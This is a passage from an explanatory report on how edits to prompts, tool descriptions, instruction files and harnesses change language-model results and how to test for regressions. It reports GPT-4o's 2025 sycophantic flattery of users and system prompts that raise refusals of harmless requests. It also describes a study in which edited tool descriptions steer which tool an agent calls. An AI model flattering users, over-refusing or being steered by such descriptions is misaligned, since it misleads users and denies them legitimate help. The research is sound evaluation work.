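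The reason Anthropic's first tests missed the effect of the length limit is still unclear. More runs would have helped if the tests had too few tasks, but not if they lacked the kind of task that the limit harmed. InfoQ attributes the miss to a suite that was too narrow, and Anthropic's decision to use a broader one supports that explanation.

### Looking inside the average

A change that badly affects one group of users can be hard to detect in overall results. If a tenth of coding sessions include a long break and a bug lowers success in those sessions from 80 to 65 percent, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 points. Detecting that drop without pairing would take about 11,500 sessions per version. A team that analyzed the interrupted sessions separately would need only about 135 of them per version.

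Ma and colleagues found this kind of concentration in their data. In GitHub discussions, 90 percent of the newly wrong labels were on toxic posts, although only 42.5 percent of the posts were toxic. A site using the model for moderation would have let more abuse through, and the average showed only part of the problem.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested two changes that the developers of mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent, had made to its prompts. They ran the agent on 500 software issues with the prompts from before and after each change. One change reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command, and the share of issues solved fell from 56.4 to 50.6 percent. The other mainly replaced a strict text format for commands with standard tool calls, and the share rose from 37.8 to 62.4 percent. Few people would have guessed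 that new submission instructions would lower the share solved by almost 6 points. If the two runs had used separate samples of issues, the standard error would have been about 3.1 points and this drop would have fallen just short of statistical significance.

The researchers then divided the issues into small groups in which the agent behaved similarly. Under the revision that raised the total by almost 25 points, results got worse in 12 of 60 groups. Some of those declines are probably noise, since most groups had fewer than ten issues and one extra failure could make a group count as worse. To save runs, CASPER tries one to four issues from each group on the new version, estimates which groups have probably got worse, and fully tests those first. This found the worse groups sooner than testing in random order.

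Checking many groups makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unaffected groups and a 5 percent false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team can set a stricter limit for each group, or run more cases from any group that does badly before deciding anything.

### Deciding whether to release

The team should choose its threshold before it sees the results. Suppose it will accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points, and a run of 200 paired tasks gives ten losses and ten gains. The measured effect is zero, but the 95 percent range is about 4.4 points either way. The true loss could still exceed 3 points, so "no regressions" would be a misleading summary. Kaplan argues that anyone who reports no change should also report how large a change the test could have missed.

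In *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a regression test can pass, fail or be inconclusive, and an inconclusive result means that the team needs more runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 runs may be low. With the 90 percent power he assumes, detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent between two separate samples takes about 320 runs per version.

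One of Bhardwaj's remedies is to check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. The method dates from the 1940s and adjusts for the repeated checking, because stopping at the first significant result would produce many more false alarms. In his experiments it reduced the number of runs by 78 percent. Those experiments covered only three scenarios, and their 7,605 runs cost 227 dollars, about 3 cents each. They therefore provide little evidence about agents whose runs cost several dollars and vary in more ways.

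### Lines that act together

Anthropic traced the drop to the length limit by ablation, which measures what a line does when all the others are present. Ablation can completely miss a line's effect if another line has the same effect.

In a hypothetical prompt with three lines, line A limits the length of answers, line B tells the model to be concise, and line C is about something else. Either A or B alone lowers the share of tasks solved from 80 to 77 percent, and both together lower it no further. Including or omitting each line gives eight possible prompts. The full prompt and the three versions with one line removed cover four of them.

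| Lines present | Tasks solved | Tested by removing one line at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 77% | Yes |
| B, C | 77% | Yes |
| A, C | 77% | Yes |
| A, B | 77% | Yes |
| A | 77% | No |
| B | 77% | No |
| C | 80% | No |
| None | 80% | No |

All four tested prompts score 77 percent, so no line appears to matter in the ablations. Removing A and B together would recover the 3 points, but nobody has tried it.

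Two prompt lines can also be harmless separately but harmful together. Removing either one then solves the problem, and the team blames whichever it removes first. This may have happened with the length limit, which Anthropic says hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Anthropic does not say which changes those were, or whether its weeks of tests used a prompt that already contained them. If the tests didn't include them, the length limit could have been harmless in testing and hurt quality only when combined with those changes.

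*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines an interaction as the actual result minus the result expected from adding up the separate effects. If two prompt lines each have no effect alone but together lower an 80 percent score to 77, the interaction is −3 points. The paper tests all 27 combinations of three formats, three personas and three versions of urgency. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that, in general, experiments that vary one factor at a time can't discover an advantage that depends on two factors together.

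Yang and colleagues found that instructions in a prompt can interfere with each other. Models followed 98.7 percent of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o followed 85.0 percent and a Llama model 79.7 percent. Some of the requirements conflicted, but many of the ones the models missed had no obvious conflict with the others. A team that tested the 19 requirements separately would have greatly overestimated how many the models would follow in the full prompt.

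Testing every combination of lines soon becomes impractical, since even a ten-line prompt has 1,024. Testing a 20-line prompt with each line and each pair of lines removed takes 211 versions, including the original. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) codes each part of a prompt as present or absent and fits a statistical model to the scores, with extra terms for parts that appear together. *TCARD* (2026) chooses a small, balanced selection of the possible prompts. It screened 15 optional components, three at a time, using 21 of the 455 possible prompts and testing each on 200 math problems. This design can rank the components by their average effect, but 21 scores are too few to estimate a separate effect for each of the 105 pairs.

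Interactions also take more runs to measure. To find out whether line A does more harm when line B is present, the team has to compare two differences, each with its own noise. With separate samples, detecting a 3-point interaction takes close to 6,000 runs of each of four prompts, while detecting a 3-point effect from a single line takes 2,900 runs of each of two prompts. Few teams will do this for every pair. A more realistic plan is to test the complete prompt that will be released, remove lines in groups that seem related, and test every combination only for a few lines that someone already suspects.

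### Releasing gradually

Even a good test set will miss some of the cases that real users bring. In a gradual release, developers give the new version to a small share of users first and compare their results with everyone else's. If a product has 100,000 sessions a day and 1 percent of them get the new prompt, developers collect about 3,000 sessions in three days. That is enough for a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80 to 77 percent, if they can tell which sessions succeeded. In practice they need more, because one person's sessions resemble each other. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable, along with "soak periods", in which a change stays in limited use for a time before wider release. This would have helped with the caching bug only if someone had looked at resumed sessions or at how fast users were using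 up their limits.

A gradual release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. The update changed the model's weights, not its configuration, but it went through the same kinds of checks that companies use for prompts.

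OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of the evaluations and trial results, despite the testers' unease.

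More trial users would not have changed the result, only measured the same preference more precisely. The trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks the training had a similar weakness. The update added a reward based on users' ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It also included other changes, such as fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, much as lines in a prompt can combine to change behavior.

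OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the earlier model, which took about a day. The prompt edit was therefore an emergency repair, with much less time for testing than the update itself. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when trial results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. This could reveal problems that don't show up in ratings, although volunteers may also favor flattering responses.

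## How much rewording and reformatting a prompt changes results

Regression tests compare two prompts, but researchers who study prompt sensitivity compare many prompts with the same meaning and record how much the scores differ. Their results show how much an edit can change a model's behavior even when the instructions still mean the same thing.

### FormatSpread

The best-known measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only the layout of prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new case to solve, all in a template such as "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)". Their tool, FormatSpread, uses a small grammar to generate equivalent templates, meaning ones with the same labels in the same structure. It can change the capitalization of labels,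 the separator between a label and its text, and the separator between fields. In a list of options, it can also change the numbering (letters, digits or Roman numerals) and the brackets around each number. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Measuring it in full for 320 formats on 1,000 test cases would take 320,000 model runs. FormatSpread works within a fixed budget by using Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy,

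Beta(α + S, β + N − S),

where N is the number of cases run with that format so far and S is the number answered correctly. The constants α and β set a starting guess near the accuracy of the original format. In each round, the program draws a random value from every format's distribution and runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new cases. A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws high and gets another try. A format that has clearly done badly rarely does. Halfway through the budget, the program begins picking the lowest draw instead, to find the worst format. With 51,200 runs, 16 percent of the full number, it came within 1 percentage point of the true spread. Dividing the same runs equally among the formats came within 4.

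The experiments covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and used models that are now several generations old. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. In one task, which asked for the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent.

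The spread between the best and worst formats is larger than the effect of a typical edit, because it compares the two extremes and tends to grow as researchers try more formats. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of accuracy on the median task was about 4 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, two formats picked at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, or about 4.5 points, which is a better guess at the effect of an arbitrary layout change on one of these older models.

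### Why there is no rule about colons

A team could turn such results into rules, such as that a certain separator lowers accuracy, if single formatting choices had consistent effects. Sclar and colleagues tested this by grouping the 500 formats for each of 31 tasks by one choice at a time. They counted a weak difference if the middle half of the accuracies for one option didn't overlap with the middle half for another. Separators produced a weak difference on 43 percent of tasks, numbering styles on 45 percent, capitalization on 3 percent and bracket style on none.

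Capitals can still matter in a particular prompt. Changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61 to 71 percent on one task, while putting them in capitals raised it from 37 to 44 percent on another. The effect depends on the task and the rest of the layout, so a general rule about capitals would predict the wrong direction for many prompts.

Results also transferred poorly between models. If one format did worse than another on Llama-2-7B, it also did worse on Llama-2-13B 57 percent of the time. Even between Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 61 percent. A team that used its old model's results to predict whether a formatting change would help or hurt a new model would do only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

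Successive small format changes didn't move accuracy in a consistent direction either. When the researchers made two single changes in a row, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since they ran each format on only 250 cases and most single changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points.

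A later experiment did find some regularity. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character between solved examples, trying 30 of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 16 to 29 points for four open models. A line break and an exclamation mark did well across three model families and three benchmarks, but the worst character was "&" for Llama 3.1 8B, "#" for Qwen and "?" for Gemma. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 46 points, but its score of 33 percent with "?" was an outlier, since its average was 69 percent. Telling the model which character separated the examples usually helped, which suggests that the models lost some accuracy because they had trouble recognizing where one example ended.

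### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A scoring program that expects just "B" may mark "The answer is B" wrong. A prompt edit that changes only how a model phrases its answers can therefore cause a large change in measured accuracy when scoring is strict.

The FormatSpread experiments also suggest that the scoring method affects how much formatting matters. Their main results used ranking, which selects the valid option to which the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers instead required the output to begin with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The share of single changes that moved accuracy by at least 5 points rose from 11 to 24 percent. In a list of examples scored this way, the order of the two stereotype templates was reversed, and the version with colons scored 61 percent while the version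 without scored 33 percent. If both lists used the same model, as seems likely, the scoring method reversed the apparent effect of the edit.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported by researchers comes from how responses are scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. For five of the benchmarks, they scored the responses both conventionally and with a second model as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and assessed whether the response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25 and 90 percent under conventional scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

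The ranking of models also became more stable across templates. Among four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order and a value near 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions, the ranking was equally stable under both methods. This supports the paper's explanation, since it shows that a careful program can do as well as a judge.

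People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues also found that 73 percent of questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which they read as stability. The other 27 percent changed between right and wrong at least once, and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, 48 percent did. Their agreement statistic, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, gives an estimate of how often two randomly chosen templates disagree about a question. The rate is (1 − 0.81) × 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. Since 2p(1 − p) can't exceed one half, two templates disagree on at most about 9.5 percent of questions on average. As in the reruns by Kübler and colleagues, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel in the total.

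Later work has questioned the remedy, because a judge is also a language model with a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the judge's instructions can change the results and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models under test. The judges varied more than the human annotators. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent judge prompts changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that some of this variation is the judge's ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of wording.

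These findings probably cast little doubt on the ARC-Challenge results, because Hua and colleagues got almost the same figures with a different judge model, and their judge only had to compare a response with a known correct answer. The judge's instructions could matter more when it has to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal, or which of two essays is better. A team measuring such behavior can use several wordings of the judge prompt and combine the verdicts, which *Prompt Lottery* found much more reliable.

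Whether a badly formatted answer is a real failure also depends on whether a person or a program reads it. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions to four older open models in five layouts and collected 140,000 outputs. The average gap between the best and worst layout was 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4. When a prompt asked Phi-4 for JSON, a strict text format that other software can read, the model wrapped 85 percent of its outputs in the marks used to display code, and the scoring program could read only 3 percent of its answers. A person would have understood many of the others, so the score is a misleading measure of Phi-4's knowledge. But a product that passes the model's output straight to another program would break. Some model providers offer a setting that forces valid JSON, which removes most of this risk. Mehta also cut outputs off after 24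 tokens, which probably lowered scores for the layout that asked for reasoning before the answer.

### Newer models

More capable models seem less sensitive to wording when their answers are easy to score. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One condition had no system prompt, another had a prompt that described an expert instructor and set out a method, and a third had a prompt that required a single-letter answer. Across these conditions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0.

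Scores that close to 100 have little room to vary, but that doesn't fully explain the small differences, because two small reasoning models that scored around 60 percent also varied by 1.5 points or less. One of these models had seemed highly sensitive on a shorter test of 77 questions, where its scores ranged from 53 to 70 percent, but the larger test showed no such effect.

Other comparisons suggest that sensitivity falls as models improve. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier work that gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same system prompt in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was best everywhere, and the stronger model was less sensitive but still affected. In *SPRIG*, Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that would raise average scores on 42 benchmarks. This approach improved scores by about 10 percent on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters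 but had minimal effect on larger ones. Size alone may not reduce sensitivity, however. Su and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B more sensitive than the 8B version on one of their three benchmarks, with a gap of 40 points between characters.

### System prompts and refusals

Accuracy on exam questions is a poor guide to refusals, where the right behavior depends partly on what the developer wants. The most relevant recent measurements are in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had three versions: vague, explicit, and explicit with a default for doubtful cases. Each version had several wordings.

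A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at spotting unsafe requests, or only that it refuses more of everything. To separate the two, the researchers used signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, FA the share of safe requests it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

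A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it is more likely to refuse either kind.

The system prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.55 with prompts to answer and 0.30 with prompts to refuse. The averages for d′ mostly stayed close together, and their differences were not consistent across models. With d′ at 2.35, the middle of its range, this drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73 to 81 percent and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent. More explicit instructions also made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A team that adds a precise safety rule should therefore check whether it worsens responses to harmless requests, which was also the worry about Anthropic's medicine instruction for Haiku.

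The direction was the same in all 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It was nearly random for changes to separators and capitals, but consistent here because the prompts told the models to refuse or to answer. The evidence for the newest models is limited, because the researchers tested the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. They tested the ten open models on 850 each, and if the direction were random, all ten would shift this way about once in a thousand tries.

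Even an edit with a clear purpose can fail to achieve it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models managed a simulated budget, and one version of the system prompt explicitly required them to use all of it. Most models then strayed from their goal about as much as before or slightly less, but Gemini 2.5 Flash strayed slightly more.

### Exam-like and deployment-like wording

A test can also mislead if its prompts are worded differently from those in the product. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same tasks in two styles. The exam-like prompts had formal headings and asked for step-by-step work. The deployment-like ones were casual and asked only for the answer. On arithmetic, with 50 runs of each style at each level of reasoning effort, the exam-like wording had these effects:

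| Measure | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | +363 characters | +296 characters |
| Replies containing only the answer | −42 points | −40 points |
| Correct answers | +2 points | +12 points |

The standard error of a difference between two groups of 50 is at most 10 percentage points, so the fall in bare answers is clear, but the gain in accuracy could be luck. On code repair, exam-like wording at high effort raised the share of replies in the required format by 26 points but did not raise the share that passed the checks on the fix itself. That comparison used only 19 tasks.

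One prompt style asked for steps and the other for a bare answer, so most of the difference in length and format could come from the model following instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model recognized a test, despite the paper's title. (Whether models do recognize tests matters more for replayed conversations.) Even so, a developer who tests with exam-like prompts could greatly underestimate how often the product will give a bare answer.

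Prompts that praised confidence produced eight wrong answers with no sign of doubt, compared with four for prompts that praised caution. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but a change in tone could plausibly affect what kind of mistakes a model makes more than how many it makes.

### Using a spread in a forecast

Suppose the team behind the shop's support assistant writes a dozen equivalent versions of its system prompt and runs them all on the same requests. The refusal rate averages 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points between versions. If the differences follow a bell curve, the gap between two versions has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so the forecast for the next harmless rewording would be no change, give or take about 5.5 points. The team would need around 2,000 requests per version to measure the variation between versions, because with 100,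 sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

The forecast can't show whether the next version's result will be higher or lower than the current one's. It also covers only the kind of edit the team sampled. The line that told Grok to match the tone of a thread was a new instruction, and testing with moved commas and synonyms would not have shown what it could do. But the range does help the team interpret a result. If a new instruction raises refusals by 3 points, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning might have done the same, so the team shouldn't be too sure that the instruction's content caused the increase.

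Predicting whether an edit will help or hurt requires information about that particular edit and model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) framed this as a prediction task and reported that models could write variations of a prompt but couldn't predict which would work best. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a small model trained on the scores of 10,000 system prompts. Its rankings of new prompts had an average correlation of 0.59 with the measured rankings. Those prompts differed in content, such as whether they told the model to break a problem into steps, and the researchers had to train a separate predictor for each model.

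## How much changes to tools, context files and surrounding software change results

Besides the system prompt, companies change tools, instruction files, computing resources and the software that handles the conversation history. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from agents.

### Rewriting a tool's description

To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of text with the tool's name and inputs. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model's input normally includes the tool's description, but not its code or any record of how well it has worked. If two tools could do the same job, which one the model calls depends on how the text about them changes the probability of writing each name.

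Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a description alone can change that choice. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each of which needed one tool, and gave the model two copies of that tool. The copies worked identically and their names differed only by a number at the end, but one had an edited description. They then counted how often the model used each copy correctly, allowing it to call both.

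The order of the tools mattered even when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool on the list for 80 percent of requests and the second for 14 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first for 77 percent and the second for none. A harness update that sorted the tools alphabetically could therefore change which of two similar tools a model uses. To cancel out the effect of order in their results, the researchers ran every request with the tools in both orders.

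The table shows how many times each model correctly used the edited copy for each correct use of the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective and says to use it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "This function is maintained." | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
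| Claims over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Casual tone | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Most people could have forecast the direction of the effect in the top row, because the added sentence is an instruction to call the tool. The word "maintained" made GPT-4.1 use a tool almost five times as often as an otherwise identical one without it, but had no such effect on Qwen, and few people would have guessed either result.

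The effects of combining edits were even less predictable. With only the sentence about effectiveness added, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used the edited tool correctly for 87 percent of requests and never used the original. Each of the other five edits, or a close variant of it, also made o4-mini favor the edited tool. But with all six in one description, the edited tool led by only 45 percent to 38. A forecast based on adding up the separate effects would have been that o4-mini would almost always choose the edited tool over the original. The cause is unclear, but lines in the prompt interacted here too, as in the ablations of Claude Code.

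A test of task success would have missed all of this, because GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two tools correctly for 81 percent of requests whether the descriptions were identical or one copy had all six edits. A company would still care about the change if one tool cost more, ran more slowly or sent customers' data to another firm. Regression tests for tool descriptions should therefore record which tools the model calls as well as whether it succeeds.

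The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a description can change which tool a model picks in an ordinary product. It used two copies of the same tool, so only the descriptions could favor one over the other, whereas a product's tools usually do different things and the request favors one of them. Most of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested were also small, and all of them are now old.

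### Instruction files for coding agents

More than 60,000 open-source projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. It typically describes how the project's folders are organized, which commands run the tests and what style the code should follow. The harness adds the file to the model's context at the start of each task. Companies that make coding agents recommend writing such a file, and some agents can generate it.

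Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues in popular projects, and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task both without a file and with a model-generated one. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own files. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

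| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | 300 from SWE-bench | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated by a model | 138 new tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new tasks | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The increases in cost for the generated files clearly were.

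The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program for installing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that evidence that an agent read and followed a file shows the instructions reached it, but success and cost are needed to judge whether they helped.

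Agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with an overview of the code as without one. Vendors recommend overviews to help agents find the right part of the code, and eight of the 12 developer-written instruction files had one. GPT-5.1 Mini took more steps with an overview. It ran commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes several times, even though the harness had already put the text in its context.

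Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should leave out generated files for now and write down only what an agent can't learn elsewhere in the project. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Four agents on 138 tasks give 552 pairs of results. If the two results differ in 10 percent of pairs, a paired test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 4 points. If they differ in 20 percent, the change must be about 5 points for the same chance of detection. The experiment would therefore usually miss a real gain of 2.4 points.

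They also ran each task only once per setting. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending only on which run they picked. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) runs each task three times, with two agents and three ways of supplying the file. The repeated runs reduce the noise, but the initial batch had only 12 tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

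A team may also use an instruction file for goals that tests may not check, such as following naming conventions or avoiding a certain library. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that a short instruction might also save more work than it adds by preventing a common mistake. For example, if a project's tests fail without a special setting, naming that setting in the file could save every agent several failed attempts.

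### Memory and time limits

An agent that writes programs usually runs them in a container, an isolated environment with a set share of a larger machine's memory and processing power. These limits determine which of the agent's actions work, even though the model doesn't read them as instructions.

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested how memory and processing power affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of both resources. Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, a difference about as large as the effect of the new submission instructions in mini-swe-agent.

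With strict limits, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, typically because the system shut down a container that briefly used too much memory. Without limits, only 0.5 percent did. The success rate rose by close to the same 5.3 points, so an engineer could have forecast the gain fairly accurately from the error rates, but fewer crashes were not the main reason for it. Tripling the limits cut errors by 3.7 points without a statistically significant change in success, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Removing the limits altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet success rose by almost 4 points because agents had enough memory to use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

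One task was to build a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing the usual Python data analysis packages, and when memory was tightly limited, the container ran out before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematical code themselves, which used far less memory. An instruction to "use standard libraries where possible" could therefore help an agent in a test environment with plenty of memory but make it fail the same task on a customer's smaller machine.

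The effect of resources also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, running each ten times, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect of time limits. An edit that makes an agent take more steps, as the instruction files did, could push more runs past a time limit even if the extra steps are useful.

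Anthropic advises skepticism about differences of less than 3 points between published agent scores unless the tests are known to have used the same resources. To address this, Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets time, processor and memory limits by first running the tasks with generous limits and then choosing ones that don't affect the results. It has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version.

Test environments can also change by themselves. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of them caused by changes to outside software after the benchmark's release. Fixing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost the same, so comparisons made under the same conditions can hold even when defects distort the scores. But those 19 agents presumably differed much more than two versions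 of one product do. A team that compares this week's edit with a score from three months ago could easily mistake a change in the environment for an effect of the edit, so it should run both versions again at about the same time.

### One model, two harnesses

The largest effects came from changing what the harness lets a model remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules by trial and error, and its score depends on how efficiently it completes the levels compared with people.

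In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarized old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each change.

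ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now tests models with both a standard and an adapted harness. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The adapted harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September's model, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize on that model's November successor in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

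| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, OpenAI's official score rose from 7.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra. That improvement came from the model, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. But ARC Prize's results list shows 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 without naming the harness, so a reader who compares the two would attribute the whole 92-point difference to the new model.

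The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum with the standard harness, but between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort level with the adapted one. A team that measured the effect of reasoning effort on the standard harness would have greatly overestimated its effect on the adapted one. Few people would have forecast that, with the standard harness, the model would score 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low effort.

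OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is better for comparing models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI prefers settings that match its own products, while ARC Prize wants the same conditions for everyone. A company that wants to know how its product will behave should test with the harness its customers will use.

Losing memory predictably hurt performance, but the size of the effect was much harder to predict. A model that forgets its plans after every move should do worse, as Claude Code did when a caching bug kept deleting its reasoning. OpenAI knew its own model and how it was trained, yet the low scores puzzled it until it examined the runs. It wrote that the same kind of harness problem had surprised it before.

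### How an early difference spreads

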